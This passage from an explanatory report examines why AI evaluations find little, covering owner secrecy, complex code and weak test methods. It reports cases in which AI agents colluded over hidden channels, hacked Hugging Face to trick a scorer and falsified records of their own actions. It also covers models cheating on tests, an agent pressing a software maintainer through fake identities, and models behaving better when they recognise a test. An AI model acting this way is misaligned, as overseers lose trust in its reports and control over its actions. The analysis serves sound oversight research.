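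The effect of secrecy about internals therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Secrecy hardly changes the cost of a fairness audit. It makes lie detection more expensive, though an owner who won't show internals could partly compensate by allowing more queries. If the answers are manipulated, an evaluator who sees only predictions gains nothing by spending more. The same is true in the trust game once the inspection cost passes the limit.

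These results probably overstate how well a real evaluator would do. To train the probes, Goyal and colleagues needed examples they already knew to be honest or dishonest, which an evaluator may not have. The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model changes its usual answer under pressure, the probe did no better than chance for two of the language models. More access sometimes made the results on new lies worse, perhaps because the probe had learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie rather than lying itself. So access to internals may be necessary for some audits, but evaluators also need methods that work on a dishonest model they haven't seen before.

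*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested how access affects what human investigators find. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted the automated scorers used in AI training would rate highly, including things users wouldn't want, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model, without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. All three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

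This is suggestive, but only one team had restricted access, and it may just have been less skilled or less lucky. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, and the game doesn't show which it needed. If it needed only the training data, an owner could share that data, protect its weights completely, and still let an evaluator find the problem.

### The Hugging Face investigation

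In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms of access, so it shows how particular restrictions affected a real evaluation.

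Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

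OpenAI had asked for the last of these. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

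#### How the findings changed with access

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site. They began with about 80 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day. They told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data was.

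OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that had written them, but succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

The investigators had already proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantial extra time, and the investigators agreed to continue as long as they could describe the gaps. But in mid-August OpenAI gave them two more days and about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. This time, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them, and concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages.

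The extra access changed the answer on concealment, one of the seven questions. The investigators learned only on the last visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small and obvious tests, but a report written a week earlier would have missed them.

It isn't clear how much of the earlier gap was due to secrecy. OpenAI was still investigating the incident, and the records were enormous, so some of the delay would probably have happened without secrecy. An evaluator with a fixed deadline would have had to publish the weaker report whatever caused the delay.

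#### What they could not examine

About 95% of the agents were copies of a model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the Hugging Face incident, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done, but couldn't test what they would do in other circumstances. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so testing before public release would not have covered it.

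They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself supplied about 5% of the agents. The model made mistakes that they were slow to catch, and it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them but couldn't rule that out.

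OpenAI did help in other ways. Nine of its researchers answered questions at some length, and the company raised the investigators' query limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. METR and Redwood took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

#### What they found

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks.

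Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did. The investigators knew this because OpenAI had given them the raw reasoning text. A record of the agents' actions alone would have shown the break-in but little about why the agents took part.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's report, released the same day, was 37. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

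#### How independent was it?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators marked many of the cuts and stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust this statement, but an evaluator forbidden to mention redactions could not have made it.

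The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they wrote that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They still stood by their substantive conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

Some readers were much less satisfied. One commenter on the version posted to the online forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI controlled the text and any future access. Another objected to the small team, the seven questions and the narrow range of dates. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more data. The harshest of these critics blamed OpenAI's terms rather than the investigators.

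The agreement's scope probably limited the investigation more than the redactions did. OpenAI let the investigators publish findings that reflected badly on its models, which is some evidence that it didn't use its redaction rights to hide unfavorable results. But the agreement didn't cover the questions most directly about the company's conduct, such as why its safeguards had failed, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account for those.

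### What the owners' reasons justify

Owners give four main reasons for secrecy: theft of the weights, loss of trade secrets, misuse and user privacy. All four are real concerns, but each justifies only some of the restrictions.

Fear of theft is a strong reason not to hand over a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse an evaluator who would work through an interface or on the owner's premises. These arrangements still leak a little information. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with ordinary query access recovered training data or used a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. But owners already accept that risk from paying customers, so it doesn't explain why they would allow a known evaluator, bound by a contract, fewer queries than a customer.

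An owner may also need to reveal less than it fears. In the lie detection experiment, most of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output. If that result holds for other audits, an owner could show that layer and keep the rest private. That layer alone wouldn't be enough for detecting manipulated answers, where the layer nearest the input also helped.

#### Trade secrets and the right to publish

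Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because evaluators remember what they have seen. The problem is worst with embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside the company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that these staff could take information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues list milder precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and limiting each person's access to the information their role requires.

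These precautions restrict what evaluators can take away, while control over publication also affects what everybody else can learn. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI took a similar position days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

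The two positions are hard to reconcile because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The details OpenAI removed about its prototype may be an example. How a company trained a model could be valuable to competitors and could also help explain why the model's agents behaved as they did.

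The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands that evaluators keep full editorial control. An owner that agreed without exceptions would have to trust the evaluator to recognise the owner's trade secrets and leave them out, which seems a lot to ask.

OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research suggests a possible compromise. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded evaluators, including Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms Apollo announced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, so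 readers would know roughly where the gaps are and could trust the affected findings less.

The agreement is stricter about conversations with employees. Apollo cannot publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule has some justification, since an employee may be mistaken or reveal a secret by accident, but it also lets the owner delay or block a finding based on what its staff said. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

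#### Misuse, privacy and time

To measure a model's dangerous abilities, evaluators may need a version without its usual safeguards, which could help a criminal. The owner can reasonably choose evaluators carefully, vet their staff, log what they do and keep the most dangerous details out of the published report. But fear of misuse is a poor reason to give a vetted evaluator only the public version, since the safeguards may hide the abilities the evaluator is trying to measure. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's filters against hacking initially hindered the analysis, so OpenAI made an exception and gave the investigators versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

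Users' privacy differs from the other reasons for secrecy because it protects people who have no say in what the owner and evaluator agree to. Training data and records of real conversations can contain personal information, so an owner shouldn't hand them over to an evaluator in bulk. The owner could remove identifying details or let the evaluator search the records on the owner's premises. Privacy is less of an obstacle when the records come from tests, as they did in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI mostly gave intellectual property as the reason for the redactions marked in that report.

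None of the four reasons does much to justify a short deadline. An evaluator with a week's access sees many of the secrets it would see in a month, although a longer visit may reveal others. A longer evaluation mainly takes more staff time and may delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could save some staff time by appointing one person to deal with evaluators and by using standard terms instead of negotiating new ones for every model. A delayed launch can be expensive, but that is a commercial reason, and an owner who blames security for a one-week deadline makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the deadline is reasonable.

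A general ban on testing is even harder to defend. A company can instead set conditions under which it won't suspend or sue people who test in good faith, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose. It still needs rules against attacking its systems, but the conditions can allow for attackers who claim to be researchers. The secrecy argument was particularly weak in Westlaw's case, because the Stanford researchers only wanted to ask a commercial product the kind of questions that lawyers were already paying to ask it.

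## How does complicated code make a system harder to inspect, even when it is disclosed?

A system can be expensive to inspect even when its owner discloses all of its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. An evaluator still has to work out what the program does, and that may take longer than anyone will pay for. Courts and car regulators ran into this problem well before AI companies did, with programs that are far easier to read than a modern AI model.

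### Eight and a half years of reading

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*, which the New Jersey Appellate Division decided in 2021, arose from a fatal shooting in Jersey City. A crime laboratory couldn't interpret the traces of DNA on a revolver, so prosecutors turned to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much more probable a DNA mixture would be if a suspect had contributed to it than if an unrelated person had. The program linked Pickett to the revolver and a ski mask, and his lawyers asked for its source code.

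Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics, opposed the request. He said the code had about 170,000 lines and estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. That is correct for one person working full time and giving every line the same attention, but a reviewer would normally run the program, search for the parts that matter and trace how it reaches a result.

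The terms Cybergenetics offered ruled out much of this. A defence expert could view the code on the company's computer, under video surveillance, and take notes by hand. The expert couldn't run the code, and breaching the terms carried an automatic fine of $1,000,000. Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer advising the defence, objected that nobody could inspect the program rigorously that way. Such terms would be a nuisance when reviewing a thousand lines of code, but with 170,000 lines they push the reviewer towards the slow method on which Perlin based his estimate.

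The court ordered Cybergenetics to disclose the code under a protective order, which binds the recipients to secrecy. It also ordered the company to disclose the records of the program's design, testing, bugs and changes. Two software experts, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, had told the court that these records would help reviewers find their way through the code.

Few defendants get access to the source code. *TrueAllele® Source Code*, Cybergenetics' own list of rulings, includes 14 cases that ended with a court refusing access and two in which a court ordered it. For Pickett, it lists a protective order in March 2021 and a motion for leave to appeal three weeks later, but no outcome.

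### Is testing enough?

In March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected another defendant's request for TrueAllele's code in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*. Judge Bove (2026) reasoned that outsiders can test the program without reading its code, by giving it DNA mixtures whose contributors they know. The defence had the underlying algorithm, a log of changes to the code, about 27,000 DNA profiles and the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele. Perlin complains in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* that the defence tested nothing.

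This is a reasonable argument, but some of the evidence for TrueAllele was weaker than it sounds. The program reported that a match between Anderson and the DNA on a gun was 11.5 trillion times more probable than coincidence. Cybergenetics ran five unaffiliated programs on the same data, and Bove called their results similar. According to Perlin's article, two programs gave results in the trillions, one gave 111 million, and the other two gave about 1,700 and 2,300. All five linked Anderson to the gun, but the highest figure is about ten billion times the lowest. The comparison supports TrueAllele's number only if one accepts Perlin's view that the two programs with the highest results are the most powerful.

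Perlin also calculated that only one person in 146 trillion would match the DNA on the gun as strongly as Anderson did. In *United States v. Anderson*, trial judge Brann (2023) had declined to treat this as an error rate for the program, because TrueAllele produced it with the same mathematics as the match itself, and a fault in that mathematics could distort both numbers. Brann relied instead on studies using samples from known people.

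Defence experts had seen TrueAllele's code in an earlier case, for a week according to Perlin. One of them testified for Anderson, and Bove held it against the defence that he had not linked general worries about software errors to anything in TrueAllele. But at the reading speed Perlin gave, a 40-hour week covers 400 lines, about 0.25% of the code. If the program takes years to read, a week without a reported fault is very weak evidence that it has none. The expert had also wanted more access than he got.

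### What reading finds and what it misses

In another case, reading the code did reveal something important. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which also analysed DNA mixtures, and began using it in 2010. Defence lawyers who couldn't see the code built their own version with help from college interns. One of the lawyers wrote, in an account published by the forensic statistics research centre CSAFE, that the copy often gave the same answers as FST but sometimes gave different ones. The lawyers couldn't tell why, and began to worry that the mistake was theirs.

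In late 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the city to give the defence the code, and Adams reviewed it. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* reports that he found a function that discarded data in some circumstances. Outsiders had not known about the function, which contradicted the method the laboratory had described in court and in scientific papers. Heimdahl and Matthews told the New Jersey court that the function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt, although it could understate it for some samples.

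The laboratory had validated FST before using it but then changed the program. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*, examined how much these seemingly minor changes mattered. A validation study applies to the version tested, and when software is complicated, it is hard to know whether a later change was harmless. ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the secrecy order. She eventually did, and ProPublica published the code, as it reports in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

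The New Jersey court also cited STRmix, a rival of TrueAllele, as a program in which analysts had found errors after its makers had to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) disputed this, saying that outsiders had inspected the code three times without finding any fault that affected its results, although the code contained some. Of the 14 known faults in released versions, users or the STRmix team noticed three because of odd results. They found the other eleven by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's.

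STRmix has an interest in playing down code review, but in the statement it also admits that three reviews missed faults in its code. The contrast with FST makes sense because a reader can notice an extra function by comparing code with a published description, but can easily miss a slip that changes a long calculation slightly, and only in some cases. Repeating the calculation is more likely to reveal that kind of slip. Adams, who had also reviewed STRmix, testified that he had learned important things from its code that he couldn't have learned anywhere else.

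### The Volkswagen and Toyota reviews

The DNA programs don't appear to have been designed to fool inspectors, but Volkswagen's diesel software was, and it passed official emissions tests for years. Scientific American reported that the company had admitted 11 million of its vehicles carried the software. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues explained how it worked.

Regulators test cars on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds so that the results are comparable. The software tracked the distance travelled and the time taken. While these matched a known test, the car kept its emissions low. Once they no longer matched any test, the software could switch to settings that polluted more, in some cases releasing up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

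Someone reading the documentation could easily have missed this. Bosch, which made the engine computer and apparently wrote all its code, called the check an "acoustic condition", and the diagram that explains it is on page 3,102 of 8,771. Carmakers also adjusted the engine's behaviour by setting constants, and some settings turned off parts of the check. An inspector who had read all the code would therefore still have needed the constants to know whether a particular car cheated.

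Contag and colleagues worked from the software installed in the cars, along with Bosch documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Once they understood the check, they wrote a tool to search for the same pattern in other versions. They ran it on 963 versions and got results for 924, at an average of less than two minutes each. The tool flagged 406 as potentially containing the device, which was active in at least 333. Inspection therefore took far less work once somebody knew what to look for. The tool would not help much against a different trick, though. The team also found a device in the Fiat 500X that relied on a timer, which the tool was not built to detect.

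The ICCT, a research organisation that studies vehicle emissions, thinks outsiders struggle to find defeat devices because the devices sit inside sophisticated code. Its paper *Catching defeat devices* proposes a seven-step method for exposing them by testing the vehicle, which doesn't require anyone to understand the software. The tests do have to differ from the ones the manufacturer prepared for.

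Two groups of experts read Toyota's software and came to different conclusions. After drivers complained of sudden acceleration, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle. After about ten months of work, NASA's engineers reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that explained the complaints, but warned that this didn't prove there was none. Michael Barr, a software expert working for people suing Toyota, then studied the code with a small team for about 18 months.

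Barr told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 that parts of Toyota's code were too tangled to test properly. He had found that a small corruption of the computer's memory could shut down a task that helped control the throttle, and that the safeguards might not catch it. He also said NASA had wrongly believed the memory could correct its own errors. The jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash.

Barr was a paid witness, and he showed how the software could have caused the crash but did not prove that it did. His findings are therefore easier to reconcile with NASA's than the headlines suggested. NASA looked for a fault and did not find one, while Barr had more time and found a possible one. A report that finds no fault in complicated code should state how long the reviewers had and what they accepted from the owner without checking.

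### When nobody wrote the behaviour

Unlike the systems discussed so far, whose behaviour people wrote in code, a neural network has a short program and gets its behaviour almost entirely from its weights. For example, llama2.c, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2023, can run a language model from Meta in about 700 lines of code. At Perlin's rate of ten lines an hour, an evaluator would finish reading it in two weeks. The smallest Llama 2 model has about seven billion weights. Reading those at one per second would take more than 220 years, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning on its own.

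Like a neural network's weights, Volkswagen's constants were numbers that determined behaviour, but people had chosen them, and Bosch's documents listed the name and purpose of each. Training sets a network's weights automatically, so nobody can supply an equivalent document for them. The owner can hand over the training data, training code and test results, but these describe where the weights came from without explaining what they do.

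Publishing a system's code may reveal little if the system's behavior depends on trained weights that remain private. In March 2023, Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chose which posts people saw. The ranking depended on a neural network with about 48 million weights, which predicted how a user would react to each post. Twitter withheld the model weights and the training data, citing users' safety and privacy.

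The release did show how the system combined its predictions, including that a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, so outsiders could criticise that choice. But they couldn't use the code to find out which posts the network predicted people would reply to, and so which kinds of post it promoted. X published a newer version in January 2026 that leaves even more of the ranking to a neural network, so outsiders can learn less from its code about what users will see.

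### Flexible models and changed answers

An evaluator who can't interpret the weights can still ask the model questions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what this can achieve if the owner can change the model afterwards.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model approves loans at the same rate for two groups of people. The auditor knows what type of model it is, chooses some applicants and records the model's decisions. The owner can then replace the model with another of the same type. The only restriction is that the new model must make the same decisions for the audited applicants, because the auditor might ask about them again.

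If the model approves everyone above a certain income, the owner has little room to cheat. With 100 possible income levels, an auditor can find the cut-off by asking seven well-chosen questions, and the cut-off determines every other decision. But if the model can fit any pattern of decisions, an owner who has answered questions about 1,000 of a million applicants can keep those answers and change any of the other 999,000. Knowing the type of model no longer helps, because the auditor can't infer the other decisions from the answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that no method of choosing questions then protects the auditor better than picking applicants at random, which gives hardly any protection in the loan example.

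They also tested common types of model for data in tables, and found that the more flexible ones were harder to audit in this sense. The work covers only models that give yes-or-no answers. Language models are extremely flexible, so they probably have the same problem, but the proof doesn't establish this. An auditor could return later with new questions, which would make a switch riskier for the owner.

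*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), by Jade Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, considers an auditor who already knows the right answers for some cases and can notice when the model's answers are suspiciously far from them. This limits how much unfairness an owner can hide, but only if the owner doesn't know which cases the auditor has, so a public dataset won't work. The access experiments by Goyal and colleagues also suggest that an auditor needs more than a model's predictions to expose manipulated answers. But theorists have shown that some hidden behaviour can be infeasible to find even for someone who has all the weights.

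### AI as a reader of code

Perlin's estimate assumed a human reader. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. That month, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported that decomp.dev, a site for this hobby, was closing because AI had undermined the community around the work.

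TrueAllele's 170,000 lines would be about two million tokens, if a line averages a dozen tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single run of one of its hacking tests. So the length of a program is no longer a good reason to refuse disclosure, and tangled code is much less effective at keeping evaluators out than it was a few years ago.

Checking a program is still harder than rebuilding one. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that games suit AI agents because a computer can automatically compare the rebuilt version with the original. An evaluator often has nothing to compare the program with. AI should help most where the intended behaviour has been written down, as it was for FST, because it can look for places where the code departs from that description. It would also have helped with Volkswagen's software, where the question was what thousands of pages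 of functions and constants did together. Whether a tangled safeguard is good enough for a car is a matter of judgement, and an AI could get it wrong, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did with the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation.

The owner's terms of access can also prevent an expert from using AI to inspect the code, for example by allowing only handwritten notes. A protective order could instead allow a model that runs offline on the secure computer, so that the code never leaves the room.

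It is much less clear that AI makes model weights easier to inspect. A finished game comes from readable source code that people wrote, which inspectors can try to recover, but weights have no such source. AI can still do a lot of the work of studying them, such as searching training data, running thousands of experiments and proposing explanations for what parts of the network do. But an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour in every test may fail on an input nobody tried.

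In July 2025 Anthropic tested how well AI agents could audit the model with a hidden objective that its human teams had audited earlier that year. A single agent found the cause of the model's behaviour in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Today's agents are far more capable and would probably do better. However, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it, and an evaluator of a real model wouldn't know it.

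### Deliberate mess and ordinary mess

An evaluator will want to know whether the owner tangled a system on purpose, but the causes are usually ordinary, such as deadlines, staff who have left, and old code that nobody dares to remove. Everything Barr described at Toyota could have happened without anyone wanting the code to be unreadable.

The best sign of intent is a part of the system whose only use is to tell an inspection from normal operation. Contag and colleagues searched for matches with official emissions tests partly for this reason. An engine has many legitimate reasons to respond to temperature or speed, but it is very hard to think of one for recognising the exact course of a regulator's test. The timing of a change can also suggest intent. Some Volkswagen software from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating the company's cars, contained an extra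 check that made its test detection more precise.

It also helps to compare what outsiders receive with what the owner's staff use. Bosch's documents had diagrams and explanations for the engineers who had to adjust the software, while regulators measured exhaust. An evaluator can ask for whatever a new employee would get, including the design documents and the log of changes. If the owner has a clear account of the system but hands over only the raw code, it is probably making inspection harder on purpose. If its own engineers have nothing better, the complexity is probably unintentional, but this raises a different concern, that the owner may not understand the system either.

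These signs won't settle every case. FST's hidden function contradicted the laboratory's published method, but the same mismatch would appear if a laboratory had changed its program and neglected to update the description. The signs are even less useful for neural networks, because training produces unreadable weights whether or not the owner has anything to hide. For those systems, the owner's choices are easier to judge from the records it kept, such as records of what data it used and what it changed between versions.

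An evaluator doesn't always have to know whether an owner made a system complicated on purpose. A limit on inspection cost, like the one in the trust game, works the same way whether the cost comes from malice, haste or the nature of the technology. But it also turns away honest owners whose systems have to be complicated to do their job.

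## How can an AI evaluation be carried out and still find little?

An evaluation can fail even when the owner hides nothing, the system is easy to read and the evaluator acts in good faith. A bad choice of tasks, number of runs, computing budget or scoring method is enough. Some of the best-documented failures come from capable organisations that published their own mistakes.

### Weak elicitation

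Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. The evaluator has to write clear instructions, supply suitable tools and pay for enough computing to let the model finish. If the evaluator does this badly, the model gets a low score that looks the same as a weak model's.

The computing budget alone can decide the result, so AISI advises evaluators to use large token budgets in cyber tests. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network, used about $50 of computing. An evaluator who had stopped each run at $20 would probably have recorded only failures.

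Refusals cause a similar error. A model that declines to attempt a task gets the same score as one that tries and fails, unless the evaluator counts refusals separately.

### Tasks that are too easy or miss the point

Evaluators learn most from a task when the result is hard to predict. Two models now break into Zero Energy every time, so it cannot show which is stronger or how much further either could go. When a record shows only that a model failed, as GPT-5.6 Sol's does, evaluators can't tell whether the model nearly got in or barely started. Tests that award partial credit, such as AISI's 32-step simulated attack, are more informative about models that get only partway.

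In a test of how a model tends to behave, an easy task is one that gives the model no reason to misbehave. Alice, the saver in the trust game, could test her AI assistant on an account containing ten dollars. This test would be cheap, but an AI built to steal $150,000 might well leave the ten dollars alone.

Evaluators use honeypots, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence. A model may behave differently in a staged scenario than it does with its users.

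### Too few runs

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, each has a 99.9% chance of being clean, and the chance that all of them are clean is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of runs.

| Number of runs | Chance of missing the dangerous act |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

If an assistant does something dangerous in about one in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. At $50 a run, that would cost $150,000. An evaluator who does 100 runs will usually see nothing, even though an assistant handling a million similar tasks a day would do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times.

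If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in *n* runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of such behaviour is below about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). So 100 clean runs rule out only rates above roughly 3%, which is a much weaker finding than "no dangerous behaviour observed" suggests.

A few runs of a test establish little about how often a model misbehaves. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never did, but they had only about nine runs each. Nine runs without such behavior rule out only rates above about 28%, so any of those five models could go beyond the task as often as Mythos 5 did. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate is one in 35, nine runs would show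 no such behavior about three times in four.

These calculations assume that runs are independent, but real runs often aren't. In the same test, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Repeating a single prompt 3,000 times also reveals little about how the model would respond to a different prompt.

### Scoring that the model can cheat

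Evaluators usually rely on automatic scoring because nobody has time to grade thousands of runs by hand. For example, a program might check whether the model's code passes a set of tests. A model that can run code or search the internet may find a way to pass the check without doing the task.

In November 2025 the US standards institute, NIST, published an account of this problem in tests of AI agents. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule or didn't understand that it was doing something wrong. It chose this definition because it is concerned with measurement. If a model finds the answer online, its score no longer shows whether it could have worked out the answer itself, and a model that did the work honestly looks worse by comparison.

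NIST's evidence came from several other groups:

- METR saw models alter the tests or the scoring code, or find the answer that the scorer was using to check their work.
- Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, caught some of them looking up answers. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the test questions, performance fell by about 15%.
- Users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of bug-fixing, found agents searching a project's change history for information about its future state.
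- Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

The impossible tasks are useful because they have no honest solution, so every pass is a cheat. An evaluator could mix a few into an ordinary test to estimate how far to trust the other scores. Reading a sample of the transcripts also helps. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which suggests that an evaluator who reports only automatic scores is probably reporting some cheating as skill.

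### Faulty set-up

A test may also differ from the one the evaluator thinks it is running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by one evaluation partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet.

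AISI's test in July 2026 also had serious consequences, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It wanted to compare a new simulated network with an existing one, so it gave the agents the tools that a capable human attacker would have and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Across ten runs, it later counted 19 actions outside the task, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm from the attempt.

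Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered this access quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

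Some runs also had a misconfigured prompt, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. Those runs were dangerous, and they also measured ability poorly, because a failure might have reflected the prompt rather than the model. AISI has since added checks that the intended route to a solution works.

The set-up doesn't fully explain the incident, because some agents went beyond the task even with the correct instructions. In October 2026, AISI (2026) published a second account, which examined the model's part in the incident. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where,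 when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

AISI's staff are among the world's most experienced evaluators, and they caught this problem through their own procedures. An evaluator with fewer safeguards might have looked only at the scores and missed it.

### When the model recognises the test

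Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, a difficulty that neither the evaluator nor the owner chose. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) attributes this to general reasoning skills that models acquire in training, because reasoning about one's own circumstances is useful for many tasks.

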